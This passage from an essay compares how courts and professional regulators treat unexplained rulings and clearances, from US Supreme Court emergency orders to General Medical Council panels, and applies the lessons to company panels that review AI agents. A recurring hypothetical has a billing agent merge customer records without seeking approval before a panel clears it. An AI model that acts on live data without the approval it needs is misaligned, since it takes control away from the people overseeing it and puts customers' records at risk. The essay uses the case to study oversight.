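A panel can also get the same narrow reach while giving a reason. If it writes "acceptable, because the engineer had approved the change and the company could reverse it", its reason includes every factor that favors the verdict, so the two models give identical results. Later panels are no more bound than they would be by the word "acceptable" alone, but they and the developers know which facts the first panel counted. The wish to avoid spreading mistakes is therefore a rather weak argument for giving no reason, though it is a good argument for keeping the reason narrow.

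### What facts and arguments reveal about later outcomes

Valvoda and colleagues tried to find out whether a precedent's facts or its arguments reveal more about how judges decide later cases. They used cases from the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments put the facts and the legal argument under separate headings. The court has no formal doctrine of binding precedent, though there is good evidence that it follows its own decisions in practice. In this respect it resembles Meta's Oversight Board more than it does an English appeal court. From about 11,000 cases in English, they kept the 9,585 that cited at least one other case in the collection.

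They trained language models to predict which of 30 Articles of the European Convention on Human Rights and its protocols the court would find violated. One model received only the facts of the new case. A second also received the facts and outcomes of the cases the judges cited, to represent Goodhart's view. A third received the arguments and outcomes of the cited cases, to represent the conventional view, which the researchers associate with Lord Halsbury. They measured how much uncertainty about the outcome remained in each condition, in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.

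| What the model received | Remaining uncertainty (nats) | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts of the new case | 2.99 | |
| The same, plus facts and outcomes of precedents | 2.81 | 0.18 (6%) |
| The same, plus arguments and outcomes of precedents | 2.68 | 0.31 (10%) |

The arguments were about 70 per cent more informative than the facts, a statistically significant difference. (The paper's abstract gives 0.38 nats for the arguments, but its results yield 0.31.) But both contributions were modest, and about nine-tenths of the uncertainty remained even when the model had the arguments.

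The pattern varied between Articles. For freedom of expression, the precedents' arguments reduced uncertainty by 20 per cent and their facts by only 2 per cent. For the right to life, the ban on slavery, freedom of religion and freedom of assembly, the facts were more useful. Valvoda and colleagues suggest that judges have found it harder to develop a workable test for these rights, and so stay consistent by matching facts instead. If so, panels ruling on new kinds of AI conduct, for which nobody has a good test yet, might also get more from a detailed record of the facts than from a weak explanation. But there were too few cases per Article for firm conclusions, and the researchers offer other explanations, including the limits of their models.

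The comparison also has weaknesses as evidence about unexplained verdicts. In the "facts" condition, the model lacked the arguments, but the judges whose decisions it was predicting could read them. A judge's argument also usually discusses the facts that mattered, so the arguments may have helped the model partly by pointing out those facts, which Goodhart would have welcomed. Finally, the cases cited about ten others in the collection on average, but the researchers cut the combined text of the precedents to 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words, so most of the arguments never reached the model.

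Information that helps predict a decision need not have constrained it. A cited case may predict the outcome because the same judges hold the same views, or because they chose citations to suit a result they had already reached. In *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, Valvoda and Cotterell (2024) estimated how much each past case in the training data influenced a model's predictions, and compared this with the precedents that judges had relied on. The models predicted outcomes reasonably well, but the highest correlation between the two was only 0.18, and models that predicted better were no closer to judges in how they used precedent. So even if a program accurately forecast an AI panel's verdicts, that would not show that the panel was following its earlier ones. Evidence of constraint would have to come from cases that the panel would have decided differently without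 the earlier verdict.

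## How courts treat unexplained rulings as precedent

Judges sometimes openly follow a ruling without saying whether they agree with it. In the 1970s, a federal appeals court rejected a constitutional challenge to Philadelphia's ordinance on massage parlours solely because the Supreme Court had earlier dismissed a similar appeal without an opinion. The appeals court gave no view of its own on the arguments. Justice Brennan described its reasoning in a dissent when the U.S. Supreme Court (1976) declined to hear the case.

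The appeals court was applying *Hicks v. Miranda* (1975), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that its summary decisions bind lower courts. A summary decision disposes of an appeal without full argument, often in one line. At the time, federal law required the Court to accept many appeals, so it could not decline the less important ones. When it dismissed one "for want of a substantial federal question", it was ruling on the substance of the legal claim. Brennan objected that the justices gave these rulings less weight than full opinions when deciding their own later cases, but expected every other judge in the country to treat them as conclusive.

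### What a one-line affirmance settles

The Court narrowed the rule two years later. Bruce Bradley wanted to run for the Senate in Maryland as an independent, and the state kept him off the ballot because too few of his signatures were valid. He and his supporters sued, arguing that Maryland's deadline for signatures was unconstitutionally early. In a presidential election year it fell 230 to 240 days before the vote. The Supreme Court had recently affirmed, without an opinion, a decision striking down Pennsylvania's 244-day deadline, so the Maryland judges concluded that they had to rule for Bradley.

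In *Mandel v. Bradley* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court told the judges they had read too much into the affirmance, which approved the Pennsylvania judgment but not necessarily its reasoning. Lower courts could not reach the opposite conclusion on "the precise issues presented and necessarily decided", so none of them could uphold the Pennsylvania provision. But Pennsylvania had also given candidates only 21 days to collect signatures. Maryland had no such limit, which was enough to distinguish the two cases. They are also distinguishable under the result model, because Bradley lacked one of the factors that had helped the Pennsylvania challengers.

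The Pennsylvania judges had written an opinion that relied solely on the early deadline and treated the 21-day limit as valid. The Supreme Court distinguished their case by that same limit. Its affirmance gave more authority to their result but not to their reasons, so a Maryland judge erred by relying on their opinion, the only explanation in the file.

Brennan, who agreed with the outcome, explained what a judge now had to do before relying on a summary decision. The judge must read the jurisdictional statement, in which the losing party listed its questions for the Supreme Court, and check that the constitutional questions were the same as in the case at hand. The judge must then confirm that the decision did not rest, even arguably, on another ground. If it might have, the summary decision settles nothing about the constitutional question.

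Judges can mistake a dismissal for a ruling on the merits. One appeals court held that the Supreme Court had already settled a claim about the Massachusetts Democratic Party's charter by dismissing two earlier appeals on the subject. In *Hopfmann v. Connolly*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1985) pointed out that it had dismissed those appeals for lack of jurisdiction, so it had never considered the merits.

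### Unpublished opinions

Federal appeals courts also issue the opposite of a summary decision, a ruling with reasons but no precedential force. These "unpublished" opinions are usually short, and many courts long discouraged or prohibited lawyers from citing them. Levin reports in *Fairness and precedent* that more than three-quarters of the appeals decided on the merits around 2000 ended in an unpublished opinion.

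In *Anastasoff v. United States* (2000), an Eighth Circuit panel held that the court's rule denying precedential status to unpublished opinions was unconstitutional. Faye Anastasoff was claiming a tax refund, and the government said her claim had arrived a day late. An earlier panel had rejected the same legal argument in an unpublished opinion, and the judges followed that opinion despite the rule. They reasoned that the power to disregard past decisions goes beyond the "judicial" power that the Constitution gives to courts. The government then paid Anastasoff, and later that year the full Eighth Circuit (2000) vacated the panel's decision because there was nothing left to dispute, so that decision is not a precedent.

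The Ninth Circuit took the other side in *Hart v. Massanari* (2001) and upheld its rule against citing unpublished opinions. Judge Kozinski argued that an opinion meant to bind people outside the case takes far more work than a note to parties who already know the facts, because judges must anticipate how people will use each sentence in other cases. If every note were binding, he said, judges would have less time for the cases that need a careful opinion. Levin argued on fairness grounds that a large number of new precedents would hurt the litigants with the fewest resources. A national rule now lets lawyers cite any unpublished opinion issued since 2007, but each court still decides how much weight to give it.

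An AI panel could likewise give the people involved and later reviewers a written reason for its ruling, while stating that the reason binds nobody.

### The grounds an agency gave

Courts treat government agencies more strictly than they treat each other. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the managers of a utility company had bought its preferred shares while the company was reorganizing. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had to approve the reorganization, refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company. It based the refusal on principles it believed courts had established for people in positions of trust, but the Supreme Court found that courts had established no such principles. The agency's lawyers offered another justification, drawn from its experience with reorganizations, but the Court would not consider it because the SEC had not relied on it when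 making the decision.

The case went back to the SEC, which refused again, this time on the basis of its experience. The Court upheld that decision in 1947. The managers had gained only four years of delay, but the rule had made the SEC adopt the new ground as its own, and managers of other companies could then see what the agency thought of such purchases.

An appeals court that reviews a trial judge, by contrast, may uphold the ruling on any ground the record supports, because it can answer a legal question as well as the judge can. But Congress gave the SEC the job of deciding what was fair in a reorganization, and a court that supplied the missing reason would be making that decision itself. For the same reason, a court usually can't uphold an agency decision that has no stated ground, so it sends the decision back. No such rule applies to the Supreme Court's own orders, because no court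 reviews them.

### The emergency docket

Congress has since removed most of the appeals the Court had to accept, and the argument about unexplained rulings now concerns its emergency docket. Applicants there typically ask for a stay, which suspends a lower court's order while the appeal continues. The justices consider whether the applicant is likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would injure others, and what the public interest requires.

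In *255. Closing the Book on OT2025*, law professor Steve Vladeck (2026) counted 140 rulings by the full US Supreme Court on emergency applications in the term that began in October 2024, of which 31 granted relief. The next term had 133 rulings and 21 grants. About five years earlier, a typical term had 70 rulings and eight to ten grants. Just before the second term ended, Vladeck thought the justices had begun to explain their interventions more regularly. Then, on 29 September 2026, they granted a stay without explanation in a case about deporting people to countries other than their own. They also agreed to hear that case in full, with argument set for 9 December.

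The Court began to treat unexplained emergency orders as precedents during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *169. Emergency Orders as Precedents*, Vladeck traces the practice to February 2021, when the Court blocked California's restrictions on indoor worship in *South Bay II*. The majority gave no reasons. Three non-dissenting justices wrote separately, but largely about different points, so even the *Marks* rule would not have produced a shared rationale. Soon afterwards, churches in Santa Clara County challenged the county's restrictions, which differed from the state's. In *Gateway City Church v. Newsom*, the Court ruled for the churches and said that *South Bay II* "clearly dictated" the result.

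Under *Mandel*, a judge would have had to ask what *South Bay II* necessarily decided and whether the county's rules differed in any way that mattered. The Court did not say how a judge could have answered those questions. That September, Justice Alito said in a speech that "a ruling on an emergency application is not a precedent".

In 2025 the US Supreme Court tried to explain how its interim orders should affect later cases. In May, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, it let the president remove members of two independent agencies while they challenged their removal. The brief order included a view of how much harm the government would suffer if the officials stayed. In July, in *Trump v. Boyle*, the Court did the same for three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission and called the case "squarely controlled" by *Wilcox*. Interim orders, it wrote, "are not conclusive as to the merits", but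 they "inform how a court should exercise its equitable discretion in like cases". *Wilcox* therefore determined whether the three members kept their jobs during the appeal, but left open whether the president had broken the law.

It can be hard to tell which cases are "like" an earlier one. The lower courts in *Boyle* did consider *Wilcox*. The trial judge relied on it to refuse the members a preliminary injunction and granted a permanent one only later. Judge James Wynn of the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Maryland and neighbouring states, explained at some length why he thought *Wilcox* didn't settle the matter. Vladeck considers their distinctions plausible. He gives the example of two lawsuits over cancelled government funding. If the Court stayed the lower court's order in one because the plaintiffs had no right to sue, different plaintiffs could still win the other. If it did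 so because the cancellation was legal, they would probably lose. When the Court doesn't explain its order, the judge in the second case has to guess which reason it had.

### Justice Gorsuch's stronger claim

A month after *Boyle*, the Court let the National Institutes of Health cancel $780 million in research grants but left in place a ruling against the guidance behind the cancellations, according to Executive Functions' *SCOTUS Interim Orders on Executive Action (2025)*. Ballotpedia's *Supreme Court emergency orders related to the Trump administration, 2025* records that four justices would have granted the government everything it asked for and four would have granted nothing. Only Justice Amy Coney Barrett's position therefore matched the result.

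Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Kavanaugh, used the case to reprimand the trial judge for defying an earlier emergency ruling on a related issue. He wrote that any decision of the Court, at any stage of a case, is a precedent that "commands respect in lower courts". That goes further than *Boyle*, where the Court said only that interim orders "inform" a judge's discretion.

Gorsuch's argument is convincing for orders that give reasons. If the justices explain what a statute means, the explanation is just as useful even if they wrote it in a hurry. But his argument depends on a decision's reasoning, its ratio decidendi, and a bare order gives none. He also wrote for only two justices, including himself.

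### Three grades of force

In 2021 Trevor McFadden, a federal judge, and Vetan Kapoor, a Justice Department official, sorted emergency rulings into three groups. In *A Response to The Foreshadow Docket*, they defend the scheme against the law professor Bert Huang.

| The Court's ruling | Force in lower courts |
| --- | --- |
| Grants relief, with an opinion that a majority supports | Binding |
| Grants relief, without a majority opinion | Binding only on the findings the Court had to make |
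| Denies relief, without explanation | Generally none |

A denial of review has no precedential force because the justices may have thought the question wasn't worth their time. An administrative stay, which freezes a case for a few days while the justices read the papers, also has no precedential force. The middle grade extends the rule in *Mandel* to a new kind of order.

Huang argues that an emergency ruling is only a "temporary, revisable guess" about what the law will turn out to be, and is no more binding than a draft opinion. McFadden and Kapoor reply that courts often cite rulings on preliminary injunctions, which are also provisional. The Supreme Court's 2018 decision on President Trump's travel ban was one such ruling, and judges have relied on it ever since. But that decision, like most of their examples, came with a full opinion, so the reply supports the top row of the table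 better than the middle one.

For the middle grade, they rely partly on their finding that, outside death penalty cases, a party that wins a stay from the Supreme Court almost always goes on to win the case. An unexplained stay is therefore a good forecast of the outcome, but this doesn't establish that a judge has to obey it.

A stay can also be a poor forecast of the final ruling. In early 2022, the Supreme Court stayed an order that required Alabama to redraw its congressional districts, and the majority gave no reasons. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that he voted for the stay because the election was too soon. The following year, the Court affirmed the lower court's ruling against Alabama. A judge elsewhere who had taken the stay to mean that Alabama's map was lawful would have been wrong, even though the four-part test makes likely success one of the main conditions for a stay.

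### Six judges against six

The most thorough judicial argument on the subject came in a case about Social Security data. In early 2025, a team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), created by President Trump to modernize government technology, gained access to records that included Americans' bank details and medical histories. Three organizations sued, and a trial judge in Maryland barred the team from records that identified individuals. The Supreme Court stayed that injunction in June 2025. It listed the four factors for granting a stay and stated that "after review" they favoured one "under the present circumstances".

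Vladeck points out in *220. Ideology and Shadow Docket Precedent* that the government had given three different reasons why it was likely to win. The order is compatible with all three, but each would affect a later lawsuit about another agency's records very differently.

| Possible ground for the stay | Likely effect on the later lawsuit |
| --- | --- |
| The plaintiffs had no standing, because officials merely looking at data does not injure anyone | It fails too, unless somebody misused or leaked the data |
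| The agency had taken no final action that a court could review | It can go ahead if the other agency made a formal decision |
| The team's access was lawful | It depends on the privacy rules for those records and on why the team needed them |

The appeal then went to all fifteen active judges of the Fourth Circuit, who vacated the injunction in April 2026 by nine votes to six (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 2026). In *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026), the judges split six to six on whether the stay bound them as precedent, and three left the question open. Six of the nine judges in the majority believed that the stay required them to vacate, while the six dissenters held that it did not bind them. The other three judges in the majority, led by Judge Toby Heytens, voted to vacate mainly because the plaintiffs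 could still obtain damages, or an order to destroy the data, at the end of the case.

Judge Julius Richardson based his argument on the Constitution, which creates one supreme court and makes all other courts inferior to it. The justices had already stayed the same injunction, so he reasoned that they must have thought the government likely to win the appeal. Richardson admitted that the order "doesn't tell us why". In his view, the appeals judges could cite the stay or find their own ground for the same result, but they could not uphold the injunction. He applied the same principle to other cases that were sufficiently similar and still at a preliminary stage.

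Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson joined Richardson's opinion but also wrote a narrower one. He considered it decisive that the parties, the dispute and the record were the same, and saw no need to decide whether a stay should always bind judges in a separate case. He also defended brief orders, arguing that only the Supreme Court can make federal law uniform across the country and that a quick stay is better than none if lower courts are issuing chaotic rulings. He accepted that the Court would seem arbitrary if it issued such orders too often.

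Wynn replied that without reasoning, a stay's binding force "extends no further than its result". He pointed out that the two courts had faced different questions. The justices may grant a stay partly because they expect to take the case and perhaps change the law, but an appeals court must apply the law as it stands. The stay was also meant to last until the Fourth Circuit decided the appeal, and there was little point in hearing an appeal that could have only one outcome. Other appeals courts had upheld injunctions after an earlier stay, in 1971 and 2020.

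Those last points seem hard to answer. Richardson can say that the appeals judges still had some work to do, since they could choose the ground and the stay would not control the final judgment, but they could reason toward only one result. His position is strongest for the injunction that the Supreme Court had actually stayed, and much weaker when a judge has to decide whether another case is "like" it.

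Wynn also cited a March 2026 brief by a group of former judges in another Supreme Court case, *Noem v. Doe*. The judges argued that unexplained interim orders "do not bind courts in different cases" and can usefully inform a judge's discretion only if they give reasons. Eleven days later, the Court agreed to take up that dispute for a full decision instead of ruling only on the emergency application.

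The facts of the Social Security case had changed as well. After the appeals judges heard argument, the government admitted it had given the trial judge inaccurate information. The DOGE team had used an unauthorized outside server to share data, and some members might have agreed to pass data to a political group that wanted to overturn election results. Judge Robert King, who led the dissent, argued that a stay granted on the old facts could not decide an appeal on the new ones. The nine judges in the majority replied that they could consider only the record the trial judge had used. Because the justices had not said which of "the present circumstances" mattered to them, nobody could tell whether the corrections would have changed their decision.

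A different set of nine judges, Heytens's three and the six dissenters, also held that the plaintiffs had standing. Vladeck notes that this holding contradicts the Supreme Court if the Court granted the stay because the plaintiffs lacked standing. But the Court might equally have relied on one of the other two grounds. The Fourth Circuit may therefore have followed the order's result while rejecting the reason for it, and only the justices could know whether it did.

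### When an interim order becomes the final one

Soon after the Fourth Circuit ruled, the Supreme Court weakened its own statement that interim orders are not conclusive. In December 2025 it had let Texas use a new congressional map that a lower court had found was probably an unconstitutional racial gerrymander. The order was five paragraphs long, and Vladeck, in *223. The Revealing Summary Reversal in LULAC*, counts two of them as analysis. When the Court decided Texas's appeal in 2026, it reversed the lower court "for the reasons set forth" in December. Vladeck thinks the justices had nothing to add to their earlier order, not that they felt bound by it, but the effect for Texas was the same either way.

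The Shadow Docket Sunlight Act of 2025, a bill described by the Congressional Research Service, would require the Supreme Court to give written reasons for many emergency orders and record how each justice voted. McFadden and Kapoor suggest that the Court could instead state in an order that it has no precedential force, or require rapid briefing and argument during a short administrative stay. Any of these would help lower courts, which now have to work out both what an order means and how much it binds them.

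### What carries over to AI bodies

Richardson's argument depends on a hierarchy, and most AI panels don't have one. Two review panels in the same company are more like two trial judges, neither of whom has to follow the other. Microsoft's early process was a partial exception, since senior leadership decided the most serious novel cases and the Champs looked for guidance in past ones. Wilkinson's concern about uniformity applies there too, because developers shouldn't get different answers from different reviewers. But courts generally have to wait for a case before they can state a rule, whereas a company's leadership can write a policy at any time, so it has less excuse for leaving its reviewers to infer a rule from an unexplained result.

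Brennan's method for reading a summary decision also depends on having an opponent, because judges work out what a one-line ruling decided from the questions the losing side listed. Nobody argued against the billing agent, so the file may not show whether anyone asked the panel to consider the missing approval. If nobody did, the ruling of "acceptable" does not decide whether the missing approval was a problem. A company could easily fix this by having the person who opens a review write down the questions for the panel, including the best objection to the agent's conduct. Later panels could then treat an unexplained clearance as an answer to those questions only. The form should also record whether the panel decided the case at all, which would prevent the mistake the appeals court made in the Massachusetts litigation.

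Outsiders have more trouble than panels or judges working out the grounds for an unexplained ruling. Vladeck could list three possible grounds for the Social Security stay because the government's application was public. The customers whose records the billing agent merged have no such document, so they can't even narrow down the grounds.

AI panels can deal with new facts more easily than the Fourth Circuit could, because they aren't restricted to the original record. Suppose the billing company discovers a month later that the backup was corrupted and could never have restored the merged records. The panel can reopen the case, as King wanted to do. But if the verdict was only one word, the company may not realize that the case should be reopened, because nothing in the file connects the clearance to the backup.

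The *Chenery* rule probably transfers best, since it needs only someone with the power to send a decision back. Suppose the panel had written that the merge was acceptable because of the backup, and when the backup was found not to work, the company replied that the agent's credentials were valid. An internal auditor who followed *Chenery* would reject this substitute reason and ask the panel to decide again. The panel might well clear the agent a second time. But developers would then know that it considers valid credentials enough without a working backup, and anyone in the company who disagreed would have a stated reason to object to.

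## How professional regulators and research ethics committees explain a clearance

An auditor who sends back an unexplained ruling needs some idea of how much explanation is enough. English judges have worked on that question since the late 1990s, in appeals by doctors against the General Medical Council (GMC), which keeps the UK register of doctors and can suspend or remove them. The GMC's panels were more like an AI review panel than a court is, because their members were doctors and lay people who decided as a group, and the rules made no provision for dissent.

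### Three doctors who asked why they had lost

In 1998 the General Medical Council's Health Committee found that Marta Stefan's fitness to practise was seriously impaired by her mental condition, and suspended her indefinitely. She had hoped to work as a clinical assistant treating eye patients. In *Stefan v. General Medical Council* (1999), the Privy Council, which then heard doctors' appeals, said it was "not obvious" why the committee thought her fitness for such work was seriously impaired and not just impaired. No statute required the committee to explain its decision, but the judges held that it must always give at least a short statement telling the parties in broad terms why it decided as it did. They reasoned that she had a right of appeal, that the committee worked much like a court, and that its decision determined whether she could practise. They sent the case back for a new hearing,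 according to CaseMine's *Stefan v. The General Medical Council*.

The committee suspended her again in May 1999 and October 2000. For the October decision it wrote several paragraphs of reasons, which appear in the Privy Council's *Stefan v. General Medical Council* (2001). The committee named her condition and described three ways it showed. It acknowledged that the medical examiners thought she might be fit for some form of practice, but explained that it was suspending her because stress at work could make the condition more active. She lost her appeal against this decision too, and the judges called the outcome inevitable. But she could now tell from the committee's reasons that she needed evidence of how she coped under pressure, which she could not have learned from the 1998 decision.

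The Privy Council soon limited the duty. In *Gupta v The General Medical Council* (2001), the GMC had charged a general practitioner with letting her husband practise in her surgery after it had struck him off. The panel heard conflicting witnesses, announced that it found three of the four charges proved, and removed her from the register. The judges held that panels had no general duty to give reasons for findings of fact, especially when a case turned on which witnesses to believe. They said that making panels list the witnesses they believed would usually be "an essentially sterile exercise". Dr Gupta already had detailed charges, access to the transcript, and the panel's statement that much of her evidence was untruthful.

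Dr Gupta's panel wrote little more than the billing panel did, but she learned much more from its findings because each one answered a written charge.

Five years later, in the Court of Appeal's *Phipps v General Medical Council* (2006), Lord Justice Wall suggested that the duty to explain findings of fact, "exceptional in 2001", might since have become commonplace. He saw no reason to exempt doctors who judge their peers from the rule that other tribunals must make clear to the parties why one won and the other lost. His remarks did not bind later courts, because the panel in that case had explained itself adequately and the court refused to hear the appeal. Lady Justice Arden was reluctant to depart from *Gupta*. Sir Mark Potter thought the two approaches were compatible, because a panel has to spell out its reasons only if the loser could not otherwise see them.

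The Court of Appeal considered this in *Southall v General Medical Council* (2010). David Southall, a paediatrician known for his work on child abuse, had interviewed a mother in 1998 about the death of her ten-year-old son, because social workers were worried about her younger boy. She said he accused her of drugging and hanging the ten-year-old. Dr Southall accepted that she might understandably have felt accused, but denied accusing her. A social worker who sat in on the interview supported his account.

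The panel believed the mother, whom it called "clear, honest and credible". It cited notes that a psychiatrist and a solicitor took when she spoke to them over the next two days, and said the social worker's evidence was in many respects not "wholly convincing". It did not mention Dr Southall's own evidence, although he had testified on the subject for about two days. The panel found him guilty and struck him off.

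Lord Justice Leveson held that the panel was entitled to believe the mother but had not adequately explained why it did. The psychiatrist had written that the mother "felt accused", which fits Dr Southall's account at least as well as hers, and the panel never said why it rejected his account. If it thought the social worker had left a murder accusation out of her notes to protect Dr Southall, it was questioning her honesty and should have said so. The Court of Appeal asked only for "a few sentences dealing with the salient issues", and in simple disputes it would still accept a list of charges marked proved or not proved.

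The few sentences the panel wrote in *Southall* were inadequate because of what they left out. A reader could accept everything in them and still think Dr Southall was innocent. The billing panel's explanation, "acceptable, because there was a backup", has a similar weakness if the strongest complaint is that the agent never asked for approval. The panel would need one more sentence explaining why the failure to ask did not matter.

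The judge who first heard Dr Southall's appeal thought the transcript filled the gaps in the panel's reasons. Leveson doubted this, because a panel that decides for one side has not necessarily accepted all of that side's arguments. An AI company that keeps complete logs and transcripts of its reviews would face the same objection.

The written reasons also revealed a problem that a bare verdict would have hidden. When choosing its penalty, the panel said it was "extremely concerned" that Dr Southall had taken it upon himself to investigate the boy's death. The GMC had not charged him with that, and no expert had testified about how far a paediatrician may go. Leveson thought the concern might have affected how the panel judged the facts.

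The panel cleared Dr Southall of one minor charge, the GMC's allegation that he had breached a duty to build trust with the mother. It was not satisfied that he had such a duty, because she was not his patient and the local authority had hired him to write an independent report for a court. Another paediatrician writing a court report could rely on that reason. If the panel had written only "not proved", a reader might have thought that he had the duty and had fulfilled it.

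### A public body that challenges clearances

All three doctors had lost and were appealing. In *Selvanathan*, a GMC case from 2000, Lord Hope had said that panels should give reasons for deciding whether or not a doctor was guilty of serious misconduct, so the duty covered acquittals too. But he justified the duty on the ground that the losing party needs to decide whether to appeal, and a cleared doctor has no wish to appeal.

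The Professional Standards Authority (PSA), which oversees the UK's health regulators, can take a regulator's decision to court if it considers the decision too lenient. Parliament gave it this power in section 29 of the 2002 Act that created it. The Act followed a public inquiry into children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. The inquiry's chair, Ian Kennedy, reported a public perception that panels made up largely of a professional's own colleagues did not always serve patients, and he recommended a body to oversee all the health regulators. That body began work in April 2003 under a different name.

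The first big dispute was over whether this power covered acquittals. The GMC had cleared a general practitioner, Giuseppe Ruscillo, of serious professional misconduct, and the new body appealed. Dr Ruscillo argued that it could challenge only a penalty imposed after a finding of guilt. He lost before Leveson, then a High Court judge, and again in the Court of Appeal in *Council for the Regulation of Health Care Professionals v General Medical Council* (2004). The judges held that the purpose of the power applied as much to an acquittal as to a lenient penalty.

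The Professional Standards Authority (PSA) now receives the final decisions of panels at ten regulators, which cover professions from nursing to social work. *Appealing fitness to practise decisions*, its report on 2024/25, describes how it sorts them. Of 2,230 decisions, the PSA closed 621 without review because the regulator had already removed the person from the register, suspended them indefinitely or refused to restore them. It closed another 340 as low risk. Staff did an initial review of 1,216 decisions and a detailed review of 70. The PSA held meetings on 43 to decide whether the outcome was sufficient to protect the public, and it took 21 to court.

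The PSA focuses on professionals who kept their right to practise, including those whom a panel cleared completely, and leaves professionals to challenge the harshest decisions themselves. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which the person who was refused gets the explanation and the appeal.

The Professional Standards Authority wins or settles most of its appeals. In 2025/26 it received 2,213 decisions and lodged 35 appeals, up from 21 the year before, according to its one-page summary, *Appealing fitness to practise decisions*. Of the 24 appeals that ended that year, 21 were upheld or settled. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* still concludes that regulators handle most cases to a high standard, which is consistent with an appeal rate below 2 per cent.

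One clearance the PSA helped to overturn was that of Dr Dugboyele, who had sexually harassed seven colleagues over more than three years. A GMC tribunal decided that this did not impair the doctor's fitness to practise. The GMC appealed, and the PSA joined the case to argue that the tribunal had failed to assess whether the motive was sexual. The High Court saw "no credible innocent explanation" for the conduct. It ruled instead that the doctor's fitness was impaired, and a new panel had to decide the penalty. The case led the GMC to change its guidance on how to charge and consider sexual motivation.

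Regulators send the Professional Standards Authority (PSA) the decisions of formal panels, but only the most serious cases reach a panel, so the PSA's check doesn't cover complaints that a regulator closes earlier. The PSA does sometimes see how a case reached its panel. In one anonymised *Section 29 case meeting note*, PSA members complained that the GMC's case examiners had given no proper reasons for sending a case to a hearing against what looked like strong legal advice. An AI company that audited only its panel's rulings would similarly miss all the reports dismissed before the panel met.

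### How often panels explain too little

Poor explanations are among the most common complaints the Professional Standards Authority (PSA) makes about panels' decisions. Its *Learning points Bulletin* for the second half of 2025 gives the number of appeals in which the PSA argued that the panel's reasons were insufficient.

| Period | Appeals | Citing insufficient reasons | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
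| 2021/22 | 19 | 11 | 58% |
| 2022/23 | 18 | 7 | 39% |
| 2023/24 | 30 | 11 | 37% |
| 2024/25 | 21 | 12 | 57% |
| April to December 2025 | 25 | 12 | 48% |

This ground appeared in 53 of 113 appeals, nearly half, with no clear trend. The regulators mostly agree with the criticism. In the second half of 2025, nine appeals included it, and the regulator conceded all nine.

These figures don't show how often panels explain themselves badly in general. The PSA appeals decisions it thinks were too lenient, and poor reasons usually come up alongside that. When it thinks the outcome was reasonable but the explanation was weak, it normally sends the regulator a comment called a learning point. In the second half of 2025, it received 1,125 decisions and made 22 learning points about reasons. That rate, about 2 per cent, is probably an underestimate because the PSA doesn't review every decision it receives.

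In one case the PSA did not appeal, a panel found that a newly qualified professional had mistreated a patient and created a hostile workplace, and that her attitude would be hard to change. The panel suspended her without properly explaining why it had not struck her off. The PSA thought the suspension could have been reasonable if the panel had explained its reasoning better. An unexplained verdict can easily be correct, and the PSA allows for that by commenting on some decisions without appealing them.

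### Explaining departures from a rule

Much of what the PSA asks for depends on documents that the regulators wrote in advance. Each regulator's sanctions guidance lists factors that point towards a warning, a suspension or removal. Judges call the guidance an "authoritative steer". A panel may depart from it, but must give clear, substantial reasons specific to the case. It cannot simply write that removal would be "disproportionate", or quote the relevant passage of the guidance and then announce a different result.

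The PSA went to court to challenge the nine-month suspension of a nurse called Tchampet. She had slept during a night shift with a highly vulnerable child, covered the camera with a cloth, washed the child with the same cloth, and falsely recorded that she had been watching. The guidance pointed clearly towards removal, and the panel had not adequately explained why it chose suspension. The judge struck her off, calling that the "inevitable and correct" decision.

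Under *Chenery*, an American court would normally have returned such a decision to the body that made it, but English courts often don't. Of the 26 appeals that the PSA won or settled in 2024/25, 17 ended with a new penalty in place of the panel's and nine went back to the regulator. One likely reason is that the judge can use the guidance as a standard when the panel's own reasoning fails. If an AI panel had no written policy, an auditor who found its reasoning inadequate would have little basis for choosing a different answer and would have to send the case back.

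Requiring panels to explain departures from policy would also ease some of the worry about workload. If a company's policy required agents to get approval before changing live data, a panel could clear an agent that had approval with one line citing the policy. It would have to write more only if it cleared an agent that had not asked for approval, as happened in the billing case.

Judges have also widened the audience for these explanations. In *Southall* the question was whether the doctor could see why he lost. In a 2021 case about an optometrist, Honey Rose, quoted in the Professional Standards Authority's *Learning points Bulletin* (2025), the judge spoke of a duty to ensure that the public can understand decisions made "in its name". The panel had concluded that Rose no longer posed a risk, but did not explain how this fitted with its findings of serious dishonesty and limited insight.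 The Professional Standards Authority now expects someone unfamiliar with a case to be able to understand both the concern and the reason for the outcome. This is a better test for clearances than *Southall*'s, because the people disappointed by a clearance often took no part in the hearing.

Courts also give a more practical reason for requiring explanations. In 2023 a judge reviewing a GMC case could not tell from the panel's decision whether it had noticed some important issues, so she could not say whether its penalty was wrong. The court treated the lack of reasons as a serious error in its own right. Otherwise a panel could protect a bad decision from appeal by explaining it as little as possible.

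### Dismissed complaints against American judges

American federal judges are in a similar position to doctors before 2003, because other judges decide most complaints about them. Anyone may complain, and the chief judge of the regional circuit can dismiss the complaint without a formal investigation. Unlike the rules for research boards, the statute requires the chief judge to state the reasons for this kind of clearance in a written order.

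In 2004 Chief Justice Rehnquist asked a committee led by Justice Stephen Breyer to find out how well this worked. Its 2006 report, *Implementation of the Judicial Conduct and Disability Act of 1980*, drew on a sample of several hundred complaints that chief judges had closed in the preceding years. The committee considered the handling of about 3 per cent of them problematic. It also looked at 17 complaints that had attracted public attention and found problems in the handling of five (29 per cent).

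The difference arises because most complaints come from people who lost a case and object to the ruling. The statute excludes that as a ground for discipline, so a chief judge can correctly dismiss these complaints in a sentence or two. Prominent complaints more often involve disputed facts about what a judge did. Seventeen cases are too few for a precise rate, but an AI company could face the same problem. If most of its reviews are routine, a random sample of its clearances could show a low error rate even if many of the difficult ones were wrong, and the company might find out too late. It should therefore sample the difficult ones separately.

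The committee assessed how chief judges handled complaints, and a dismissal may have been correct even if it was handled badly. In 2008, partly in response to the report, the federal judiciary adopted rules that require a chief judge who dismisses a complaint to give the reasons in a written memorandum.

### Local precedents on research ethics committees

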